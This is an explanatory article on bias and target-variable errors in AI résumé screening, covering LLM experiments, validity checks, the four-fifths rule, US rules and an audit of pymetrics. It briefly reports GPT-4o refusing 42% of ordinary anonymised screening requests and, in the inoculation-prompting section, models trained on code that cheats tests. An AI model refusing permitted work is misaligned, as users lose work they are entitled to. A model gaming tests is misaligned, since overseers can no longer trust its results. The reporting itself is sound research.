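Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the result as a penalty that agentic language imposes on women, but the averages could also mean that communal language raises women's scores. Women scored 0.13 below men with agentic adverts and 0.42 above them with communal adverts. Without a neutral advert for comparison, one can't separate these explanations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also tested women and men separately and report no test of whether the effect was larger for women.

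"Cultural fit" language lowered scores for every racial group, and most for Black candidates, but White candidates still had the lowest average. It mainly removed the large advantage that other groups had over White candidates under inclusive language. The exception was Mistral, with which the other groups scored well below White candidates.

The largest limitation is that the models had almost no information about the candidates. The prompt included a gender or a race, a statement that the person was exploring new opportunities, and a note that no other background was available. With a full résumé, the models would have real information to weigh against the label, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi accept that their design probably exaggerates the effects. The task was also to recommend jobs to people, as a job board does, rather than to screen applicants. If an employer advertises that it welcomes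 candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, it arguably wants the job recommended more strongly to them.

### Scores, yes-or-no answers and comparisons

The same model can also seem stricter or more careful depending on the form of answer the employer requests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six forms. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, then made weaker versions by removing up to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding up to three preferred ones. Because they knew which version should win, they could check the model's answers in each form.

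Scores from 0 to 100 reflected these changes most reliably, while yes-or-no answers often did not change at all. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted every version in all of its yes-or-no answers. Asking the models to mark each qualification as present or absent did not solve the problem. MiniMax-M3 marked only 26% of the removed qualifications as absent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked 87%.

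Scores also create a difficulty because the employer has to choose a cut-off. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A recruiter who switched models but kept a cut-off of 60 could change who gets through without changing any stated requirement.

The models made a different kind of error when comparing candidates. All four chose the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time, which is worse than chance. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. An employer who pastes in several applications and asks for the most qualified candidate may therefore get an answer that depends partly on the order of the applications.

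Whether a prompt asks for scores or comparisons can also change which groups do well. Tan and colleagues gave 18 models résumés that differed only in languages, activities and hobbies. When the models scored each résumé separately, those with male markers ranked above those with female markers in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared each résumé with a neutral version, those with male markers still ranked higher in the Chinese and Caucasian groups, but those with female markers ranked higher in the Malay and Indian groups. Hoffmann and colleagues found in a preliminary test that Gemini gave more weight to gender, ethnicity and education when it ranked three freelancers than when it scored them one by one. They suggest that such details matter more when a model has to separate similar candidates, as it usually must to produce a shortlist of five.

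Even the role given in the prompt affects the scores. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi told the models to answer as a female job seeker instead of a recruiter, the models gave agentic and communal adverts almost the same scores, 8.35 and 8.47.

Some employers ask for a summary of each candidate and leave the decision to a person or another program. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million four-sentence summaries from four models, changing only the applicant's name. The first three sentences had to report facts from the résumé, and the last had to explain how well the person suited the job. The facts stayed largely stable, while the evaluations varied a little with the name, mostly in extreme cases, and did not consistently favour any group. Every impact ratio could therefore be close to 1 even if a particular applicant's chances depended on their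 name.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Someone who read only one of these studies could conclude that language models favour women, that they favour men, or that they are neutral.

| Study | Task | Sign of identity | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview or not, with company text | Names and pronouns, or a college | Black candidates and women |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Hiring probability for freelancers, in French | First names | Almost no average gap for developers; men for web content writers |
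| Tan and colleagues | Scores and comparisons, Singapore | Languages, activities and hobbies | Chinese and Caucasian candidates, more often men |
| Roy and colleagues | Scores and shortlisting, India | Surnames associated with caste | No significant gap |

The choice of model accounts for some of the disagreement. The clearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which gave 14 models the same prompt asking whether to advance a candidate to a phone call. The candidates in each of 24,024 pairs differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points and, in a parallel test, men by 1.9. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of them favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

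Gao and colleagues suggest that when developers tuned models after the initial training, their methods first overcorrected an old bias and then improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. But the panel includes only one model from 2023, and the study didn't vary the training, so the cause remains a guess. A model's age is also a poor guide to its behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, and a larger Llama model released four months later had none.

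The way a résumé reveals identity also matters. A first name carries almost no information about ability, so treating two names differently is hard to defend. Hobbies and languages can be more relevant. Membership of a robotics club may suggest technical interest, and Mandarin could be useful in Singapore even if the advert doesn't require it. Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking of groups was similar in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, which would be unlikely if the models were only rewarding relevant hobbies. This is a fair reply on hobbies, though it is less convincing for languages.

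Language models' preference for women's names may not depend much on country or culture. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested models in Japanese, using résumés in the standard Japanese format and a question about fit with Japanese workplace culture. Although men hold most management jobs in Japan, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale and also scored higher on cultural fit. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not significantly reduce the gap.

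Removing the names almost eliminated it, but that was almost inevitable in this experiment because the male and female prompts were otherwise identical. Real résumés contain many other clues to gender, as the study of 709,000 IT résumés showed. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, so an employer who had automated this step would have lost a large share of its assessments. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model's safety filter.

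These studies differ in several respects at once, so nobody can calculate how much each difference contributes to their disagreement. An employer therefore can't apply a result for one model and prompt to another, and many of the models tested are already well behind the newest ones.

### Changing only the employer's phrase

None of these experiments changes only the phrase "most qualified" to "best employee". Karvonen and Marks changed the company text and the selectivity instruction, Kitahara and Yamaguchi changed the advert, and Roy and colleagues changed the form of the answer. Their results make it likely that the phrase matters too, but don't show in which direction or by how much. "Qualified" might give more weight to credentials, and "best employee" to signs of reliability, but this is only a guess about how people used those words in the models' training text.

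Such an experiment would need only one set of résumés and two prompts, but the result would be hard to interpret. If changing the phrase changes two of the five names on a shortlist, reordering the résumés might have changed the same two. A researcher would have to measure that background variation first and count only the changes beyond it.

There is slightly more evidence on adding a diversity goal, though it is indirect. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates scored more than a point higher than White candidates with inclusive adverts. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, deleting the diversity passages from Meta's text made little difference. The results may differ because Kitahara and Yamaguchi used small models and gave no background for the candidates, while Karvonen and Marks used larger models and full résumés. Neither experiment included an explicit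 request for balance. A model that assesses one résumé at a time couldn't provide balance reliably anyway. It would have to assess all the applicants together, or the employer would have to apply one of the explicit rules to the model's scores.

### Instructions during training

Wording can also matter during training. In October 2025, two groups described the same technique in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. It is for training examples that show both a behaviour the developer wants and one the developer doesn't want. The developer leaves the examples unchanged but adds an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. After training, users leave the instruction out, and the model shows the unwanted behaviour less than it would have after ordinary training.

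In one demonstration, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The other group trained a model on computer programs that passed the supplied tests by cheating. The model picked up less of this habit when the training prompts asked for code that worked only on those tests.

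This probably happens because training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. With an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model already predicts a Spanish answer, so training does little to change its default language. Nothing in the instruction helps it predict the capitals, so it has to learn them.

The same idea might apply to a firm that trains a language model on its own past shortlists, in which recruiters marked women down. The labels contain the same penalty b whichever prompt the firm uses in training. If every training prompt says "shortlist the most qualified applicants", the model learns to associate the penalty with the word "qualified". If the prompts instead say "shortlist as our recruiters did, including their preference for men", the instruction already accounts for the penalty, so the model should be less likely to apply it when someone later asks for the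 most qualified applicants.

This is an extrapolation, since the two papers did not test hiring. The firm would also have to understand the bias well enough to describe it. The technique can't supply the missing outcomes for the women the firm rejected, so the model's interpretation of "qualified" would still depend partly on what it had learned before the firm applied the technique.

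## Tests that can reveal a wrong objective before use

A model with the wrong target variable can pass a held-out test and have an excellent impact ratio. Other checks can catch some of these errors before the model affects anyone's application. A team could run the six below in roughly the order listed, starting with one that needs no model and ending with one that needs live applicants.

| Check | What the team needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
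|---|---|---|---|
| Written review | The steps from goal to label, on paper | A measure that leaves out part of the goal | Errors nobody thinks of |
| Several labels | Two or more outcomes for the same people | How far the choice of label changes the shortlist | Which label is right |
| Second outcome | A result that played no part in training | High scorers who do badly by another measure | Errors that both measures share |
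| Sensitivity analysis | Labels, predictions, and a limit on how wrong the labels could be | A fairness result that depends on near-perfect labels | How wrong the labels really are |
| Paired résumés | The finished system and many pairs | Different treatment of one sign of sex or race | Other signs, and a poor target |
| Silent trial | Live applicants and, usually, months of waiting | Changes in who applies, and faulty inputs | Outcomes for people the recruiters reject |

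### Writing down the steps from goal to label

Suppose a company wants telephone support agents who are good with customers. Its developers take this to mean agents who solve customers' problems. They assume that such agents take many calls, and they choose "average calls per day in the first year" as the target variable because the phone system already logs it. In a written review, the developers record each step and their reason for it, and someone who knows the work looks for flaws in the reasoning. A supervisor would probably object to the assumption about calls, since an agent can also take many calls by hanging up early.

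*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) has a good list of questions for the reviewer. The list comes from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. These are called constructs, and "being good with customers" is another example. Construct validity is how well a measure captures its construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The last column below applies them to the invented company.

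| Aspect | Question | For calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Are any widely admired agents near the bottom? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It leaves out whether the agent solved the problem |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures that have proved sound? | Compare it with trained listeners' ratings of recorded calls |
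| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else? | Night-shift agents may simply get fewer calls |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that played no part in it? | Compare it with how many customers have to call again |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Agents should improve after training |
| Consequences | What happens when people use it? | Agents may start to rush |

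A measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a formula used to rate New York teachers by their students' test scores. One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

A reliability check can take little effort, as an example from the British benefits system Universal Credit shows. The system measured income over monthly periods counted from the date the claimant applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and therefore lose benefits. The developers could have found the error by moving the start date and seeing whether the result changed.

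An employer that uses a language model to score applicants can first score the same résumé twice to see whether the result is stable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. Stable scores are one of several requirements these models must meet under that framework.

Two measures can agree even if neither captures what it is meant to measure, as calls per day and calls per hour would. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that this would not show that any of them measures crime.

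They also insist that validity is a matter of degree. This is sensible, but a determined team could answer every question in the table and still pick calls per day because it is already logged.

### Training on several labels

The support company could train one model on calls per day, another on the share of customers who don't have to call again, and a third on whether the agent stayed a year, then compare the applicants each model recommends. It should train all three on the same past employees with the same settings. Otherwise, the shortlists might differ because of which employees have a label rather than what the label measures.

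The team also needs a baseline, because retraining on the same label with a different random sample of staff will change the shortlist too. Suppose two models trained on calls per day, using different samples, share 40 of their top 50 applicants. If models trained on different labels share 38, the choice of label hardly matters for this pool. If they share only 15, the company has to decide which outcome it wants.

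This check can't make that decision, and it can wrongly reassure a team whose labels all come from the same people. Managers who write the reviews often also decide the promotions, so a model trained on reviews and a model trained on promotions may favour the same wrong applicants. The comparison in the health-cost study was informative partly because its labels came from different kinds of record.

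### Checking scores against an outcome the model never saw

A company may have too few records of an outcome to train a model on it, but enough to test whether a model trained on a different label predicts it. This tests what Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity. They distinguish it from the usual held-out test, which uses new people but the same label the model was trained on.

Suppose the support company trains its model on calls per day and keeps 400 agents out of training. The quarter with the highest scores handle 50 calls a day and the rest handle 42, so the model passes the held-out test. Among recent applicants, it recommends 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, so it also passes the impact-ratio check. The team then checks whether customers called again about the same problem within a week, which the phone system records but the developers never used.

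| | Top quarter by score | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 50 | 42 |
| Customers who didn't call again | 60% | 75% |
| Problems solved per day | 30 | 31.5 |
| Customers who called again, per day | 20 | 10.5 |

The model is good at finding people who end calls quickly. Its high scorers take eight more calls a day, but they solve fewer problems, and almost twice as many of their customers have to ring back.

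Before abandoning the measure, the team should check whether the high-scoring agents were getting harder calls. If the company sends its fastest agents to the billing line, where customers ring back no matter who answers, the comparison is unfair and the team should repeat it separately for each line.

The second outcome is useful only if its faults differ from the label's. Suppose the label is managers' reviews, which understate women's work by b, and the second outcome understates it by c on the same scale. If résumés fully reveal sex, women's work is better by b than that of men with the same score, but the second outcome shows a difference of b − c. When b is 0.5, an unbiased outcome shows the full 0.5. If the second outcome is ratings from a different manager with much the same prejudice, c might be 0.4, and the ratings would show a difference of only 0.1. If c is also 0.5, the second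 outcome shows no difference and the model appears fair.

### How much label error a fairness result can survive

Many fairness measures compare a model's predictions with the labels, so errors in the labels can make an unfair model look fair. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to calculate how wrong such a result could be. The user supplies a diagram of what influences what, a limit on how many labels might be wrong, and anything else they know. A program then searches for the highest and lowest values the fairness measure could have under those assumptions. The only data it needs are each person's group, label and prediction, so an outside auditor could run it without seeing a résumé.

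Suppose managers rated 80 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women as good employees, and the model would have recommended 60 of those 80 men and 30 of those 40 women. It would have found 75% of the good employees of each sex, which looks fair.

If the managers underrated seven women who were good, there were actually 47 good women. If the model recommended none of those seven, it found 30 of the 47, or 64%. If it recommended all seven, it found 37, or 79%. With seven wrong labels out of 100, the true result could therefore be anywhere from 11 points against women to 4 points in their favour.

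Selection rates don't change in this example because they are calculated without labels. Across 14 standard datasets and three kinds of classifier, Fawkes and colleagues also found that comparing selection rates was the measure most robust to errors of this kind. The least robust were measures of whether a positive prediction is equally trustworthy for each group. But selection rates are robust only because they don't depend on the outcome, so they can't help a team check whether it chose the right target.

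All the datasets had at least one of three problems: a biased proxy used as the label, missing outcomes for people excluded by an earlier decision, or outcomes altered by the firm's own policy. About 60% had all three. The third problem arises when, for example, a bank charges some borrowers higher interest rates, which makes them more likely to default, and then trains a model on the defaults.

These ranges cover the worst case, and real errors may be much milder. A team that always assumed the worst would reject nearly every model, so it needs some evidence about the error rate, perhaps by asking different managers to rate a sample of work without knowing who did it.

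### Paired résumés

In a paired-résumé test, the team gives the system two versions of a résumé that differ only in one detail indicating sex or race, then compares the outputs. The test needs no labels, so biased labels can't distort it, and any consistent difference in the outputs must come from that detail.

Detecting a small preference for men takes many pairs. Suppose the system prefers the man's version in 4% of pairs, prefers the woman's in 2%, and treats the two versions alike in the rest. The team would need about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 pairs, it would expect two decisions in favour of men and one in favour of women, which could easily be chance. The team also has to run the pairs through the full prompt the employer will use, because company text can produce gaps that don't appear with a plain prompt.

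A clean result applies only to the sign that the team changed. If a classifier never sees names, swapping them won't change its scores, whatever it has learned from the rest of the résumé. In the earlier example, the word "women's" accounted for only 0.05 of a résumé's 0.475 penalty, so a paired test of that word would miss most of the penalty.

The test also doesn't show whether the target is the right one. The support company's model could give the same answer for both members of every pair and still recommend people who hang up on customers.

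### A silent trial on live applicants

In a silent trial, the system scores real applicants while recruiters make the decisions without seeing its scores. The team can check whether current applicants resemble those in the training data, whether a new application form has broken one of the inputs, and whom the system would have selected.

The value of testing a tool where it will be used is clearest in medicine. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that the health technology company Epic released in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals used the tool, but a 2021 study measured an AUROC of 0.63. A hospital might have discovered the problem itself by first running the tool on its own patients without using the predictions in their care.

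Employers learn less from such a trial than hospitals do. A hospital soon learns which patients have sepsis, but an employer may wait a year for a first performance review. It also gets reviews only for the people its recruiters hired. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the recruiters hire 50, and ten of those are also among the system's top 50. The employer will learn how those ten performed, but not how the system's other 40 choices would have performed.

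A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the system. Applicants have no reason to tailor their applications to it before it affects them, and recruiters can't defer to scores they haven't seen.

### What employers have to test

The support company's model has an impact ratio of 0.90, so it would probably satisfy the US selection guidelines even if nobody examined its target. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an employer normally complies either by validating a selection procedure or by showing that it has no adverse impact. The target is therefore examined mainly after selection rates have differed.

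Once they do, the guidelines are quite demanding. They accept evidence that scores predict job performance, that the procedure samples important parts of the job, or that it measures characteristics the job needs. An employer that relies on predicting performance must base its measure of performance on a review of the job, and the measure must represent critical or important duties, behaviours or results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) also tells employers to consider bias in choosing and applying these measures, and specifically mentions supervisors' ratings. A careful validation study could well have caught the problem with calls per day.

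The Office of Legal Counsel objects to this burden in its June 2026 opinion, which counts 34 "essential" requirements for one type of validation study. In its view, ordinary selection procedures such as aptitude tests should be presumed to be related to the job, and only those with no plausible connection to it can create liability. Calls per day is obviously connected to telephone support, so it would pass. The opinion would also require anyone who challenges a procedure to prove that an alternative has less disparate impact and works just as well. A better target variable might be such an alternative, but the employer usually holds the data needed to prove it.

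Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, takes nearly the opposite view. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that under the 1964 Civil Rights Act, the one question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This concerns the target as well as the ratio.

On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the opinion, federal officials extended approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements to 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). However, the government's personnel office, OPM, has since announced that it is removing references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, though it will still require practices to be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind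 the guidelines to the White House for review.

The opinion did not itself change the law. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says the guidelines remained in the federal code and workers could still sue over disparate impact. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the most detailed federal instructions for checking a target variable.

New York City's Local Law 144 is weaker on this point. The audit examples in the city's 2023 rule, including the one on "culture fit", only compare rates between groups.

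### The four-fifths rule as a software test

Developers often apply the four-fifths rule with a ready-made software toolkit and call the result "disparate impact". Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that this gives a regulator's rule of thumb the name of a whole body of law. Courts don't treat the rule as decisive and give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

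A court also has to decide which people to compare. If women say that a city unfairly excludes them from firefighting jobs in Brooklyn, the court might look at women in Brooklyn or in all of New York. The employer can then defend its practice as necessary to the business, and the parties may argue about alternatives. A toolkit includes none of these judgements and calculates its results from whatever rows are in the dataset, whether or not they represent the right population.

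Watkins and colleagues also show that the common software definition differs from the rule it is meant to implement. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, but the software divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If an employer selects 20% of 200 men and 40% of 100 women, the men's impact ratio is 0.5 under the guidelines, but the software reports 2.0 and flags no problem.

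The result also depends on which outcome the developer codes as "yes". In the earlier example of 200 men and 100 women, the employer invited 30% of the men and 21% of the women, for a ratio of 0.70. If the developer codes rejection as "yes", the rates become 70% for men and 79% for women. The ratio rises to 1.13, so the same decisions pass the test.

Finally, the definition allows only two groups. Suppose an employer selects 30% of white applicants, 40% of Asian applicants and 20% of Black applicants, with equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. Combining the Asian and Black applicants into one group gives a selection rate of 30%, the same as for white applicants, so the ratio is 1 even though the employer selects Black applicants at half the rate of Asian applicants.

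A competent programmer could fix all three faults in an afternoon. The legal judgements are harder to automate, but the rule is still worth calculating as a quick warning that something may need a closer look, which is how regulators use it.

### Errors that nobody can find in advance

The support company could test its target only because its phone system happened to record repeat calls. Some goals can't appear in any individual's record. Wang and colleagues give the example of a firm that hires people by their predicted sales. If the recruits are rude to customers or hard to work with, the firm's total sales may eventually fall even though each recruit meets the prediction.

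Selective labels also limit what these tests can reveal. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that the hiring platform HireVue trains its models on people its clients have already hired. A client could get the missing data by hiring some of the people it would otherwise reject, but it would then already be making real decisions in order to test the system.

The system may also change who applies. Wang and colleagues describe a group whose members stop applying to firms when the hiring algorithm assesses them badly, which leaves the algorithm with even fewer examples of that group to learn from. Ordinary monitoring can make this look like progress. Suppose a firm selects 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Women hear about this, and the next year only 50 apply, mostly the strongest. The firm selects 14 of them. If the selection rate for men stays the same, the ratio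 rises to 0.93, although fewer women have jobs. Fawkes and colleagues argue that treating the remaining applicants alike does not make a firm free of discrimination if women know to avoid it.

### The case against predictive optimisation, and the human alternative

Wang and colleagues define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight of the most consequential, including HireVue and the health-cost tool. They checked each for seven flaws, including a target that doesn't match the goal, training data that doesn't match the people assessed, and no proper way to contest a decision. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in every case.

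Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default. They want developers to have to justify each system, with the help of a list of 27 questions, whereas critics have so far had to prove harm.

The evidence for hiring is thinner than that conclusion suggests. They class their evidence of a mismatched target at HireVue as partial or circumstantial, though they attribute many such gaps to companies' secrecy. Their definition covers a model that predicts job performance but not one that copies past recruiters' decisions, because copying doesn't predict a future outcome. They accept that a model trained to copy recruiters inherits nearly all the faults of human judgement. A firm could therefore avoid their main objection by training its model to copy recruiters, even though that is often the worse target.

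One reply is that human hiring faces the same limits, since recruiters have no exact measure of a good employee either and rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, describing human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and as something people can exercise without stating a goal. They also accept a lower standard for hiring than for jailing someone before trial, because private firms have more latitude, applicants can usually try elsewhere, and a job is an opportunity rather than a punishment.

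They answer that people can argue about fairness and values as they decide, while a model applies one fixed definition to everybody. That describes a hiring committee well, but not a lone recruiter screening 200 résumés in a morning, which is the work that screening software usually replaces. At the one firm where Li and colleagues compared recruiters with algorithms, the recruiters did worse.

So the reply answers the demand that software be faultless. An employer still needs to test a model, though, because the employer doesn't know whether that model beats a particular set of recruiters. It seems fair to ask the developer for that evidence, provided the recruiters have to meet the same standard.

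Wang and colleagues also suggest a partial lottery, in which an employer sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. How much this lowers the quality of hires depends on how well the score predicts the goal. In the bell-curve example, choosing the top 5% on a score that correlates 0.5 with the goal gives hires who are 1.03 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain is only 0.21, so an employer would lose little by drawing names instead. The employer would also get performance records for some people whom neither its recruiters nor its model would have picked.

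## What deployed screening showed that earlier checks had missed

The screening company pymetrics seems to have tested its models more carefully than most of its competitors did. It said it checked each one for adverse impact before a client could use it, and in 2020 it paid academics to inspect the procedure, and it passed. In May 2026, researchers with access to the company's records of about four million applications reported that, for dozens of jobs, pymetrics' software had recommended Black or Asian applicants at much lower rates than other groups.

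### "Plays like the people we chose"

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play at least a dozen short online games, including a balloon-popping game that measures willingness to take risks. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), pymetrics trains a classifier for each client to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The label therefore records whether a player is one of the employees the client chose, and a "good candidate" is someone who plays like them.

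Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the client is supposed to choose high performers. But the model learns to distinguish them from random players, not from employees who did the job badly. Suppose 60% of a bank's chosen analysts play cautiously, compared with 40% of random players. If the model gives the two sets equal weight, a cautious player scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.5. If 60% of the bank's worst analysts also play cautiously, caution helps to identify analysts but doesn't help to pick out the good ones. The training data can't expose this mistake because they have no set of poor performers for comparison.

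### The vendor's test and the paid audit

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car. The company's own test used a third set of players, usually more than 10,000 people who had volunteered their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. The company did not give the models this information. Its data scientists searched for the combination of game features that best identified the client's employees while meeting the four-fifths rule on the third set. If no combination did both, they could ask the client for different example employees or abandon the model. An employer can add a minimum impact ratio like the four-fifths rule to its objective, but pymetrics applied the rule to earlier players instead of the people who would apply for the job.

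The auditors, from Northeastern University, inspected the code for seven completed models and the data for one of them. They tried to make the system release a biased model by feeding it distorted employee data, but failed. They also found that a second data scientist had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions. In the model they studied most closely, the lowest impact ratio stayed above 0.8 at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

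pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The auditors tried to protect their independence by publishing the contract, keeping their tests secret from pymetrics and taking all the money before they delivered their findings. The narrow scope of the audit is probably a bigger limitation than the payment. Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard, and they did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters at work. pymetrics showed them its own validation studies, but in confidence.

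The pooled results still looked good after the audit. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), prepared for New York City's law on hiring tools, covers applications from 2022, the last year of the later study. Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.915, Asian applicants 0.917 and women 0.975. BABL AI's overall verdict was "PASS", but it said it was not certifying the model as free of bias. These figures combine many jobs at many employers, which the city's rules appear to allow.

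### Pooled rates and single positions

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They first pooled all the applications, as the company had done, and then examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

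| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.82% |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes easily. Yet 10.62% of the positions with enough data show adverse impact on them, and more than a quarter of their applications went to those positions. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions partly because popular jobs attract more applications, and partly because a significance test detects a gap more easily when there are more applicants.

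There was much less adverse impact by sex, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men.

An invented example shows how pooling can hide a gap:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 120 of 300 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.63 |
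| Both together | 260 of 500 (52%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 1.00 |

The software doesn't favour Black applicants for either job, but the pooled ratio is 1. More of them applied for the warehouse job, where the software recommends most people, which offsets their low recommendation rate in finance. Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in any single job, for instance if one group mostly applies for the jobs that are hardest to get.

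The researchers' Stanford HAI summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives a slightly different example, in which the software favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them in finance, so the gaps cancel out. Here, it seems more likely that many jobs with small gaps diluted the large gaps elsewhere, or that the groups applied for different jobs, as in the table. Cancellation probably isn't the main explanation, because only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants.

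pymetrics apparently knew that positions should be tested separately. Its written procedure, which Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, tells staff to repeat the adverse-impact calculation for every combination of position and location.

Press coverage has misreported one of the main figures. The headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, says that bias affected over 25% of Black applicants, and Stanford HAI makes the same mistake. The 25.87% figure refers to applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one of the affected positions.

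Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The agreement that gave the researchers the data also allowed the company to have any repairs described in the paper, but the paper mentions none.

### Why models that passed could fail in use

Pooling explains why the published totals looked fine, but not why particular jobs had such large gaps. Pymetrics said it had tested each model separately before release, so something must have differed between the test and the model's use, and several differences are possible.

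The applicants may not have resembled the test set, which came from people who had applied to the company's earlier clients. Wilson and colleagues warned about this in their audit. Suppose a bank's model recommends 55% of White players and 50% of Black players in the test set, a ratio of 0.91. If the bank's White applicants are mostly business graduates who play much like its analysts, while its Black applicants come from more varied backgrounds, the same model might recommend 75% and 52%, a ratio of 0.69. The study covered 1,746 positions but only 555 models, so one model could also serve several positions with quite different applicants.

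Another possibility is that the models picked up race from the way people play. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, that this was a guess, and that the employees used as examples probably weren't very diverse. The auditors, Wilson and colleagues, had already found some evidence that play differs between racial groups. In the data they examined, 18% to 33% of their comparisons of game features between these groups showed significant differences, depending on the statistical test. But a model that relied heavily on such features should have failed on a racially balanced test set, so this explanation would also require some other fault in the test.

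Some models may have passed only narrowly. The search looked for the most predictive model that cleared 0.8, so a small change in the applicants could push a borderline one below the line. This can't account for most of the problem. If the software had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points. Even if the most favoured group had always got a recommendation, the ratio would be only 0.71. (The gap is probably a little exaggerated, because whichever group comes out on top has usually had some luck.)

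pymetrics may also have weakened or changed the test for some clients. One of the seven models in the audit came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to it. And the company said that it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, which the auditors did not check. The study combines four years of data and doesn't report whether pymetrics had already withdrawn some of the failing models.

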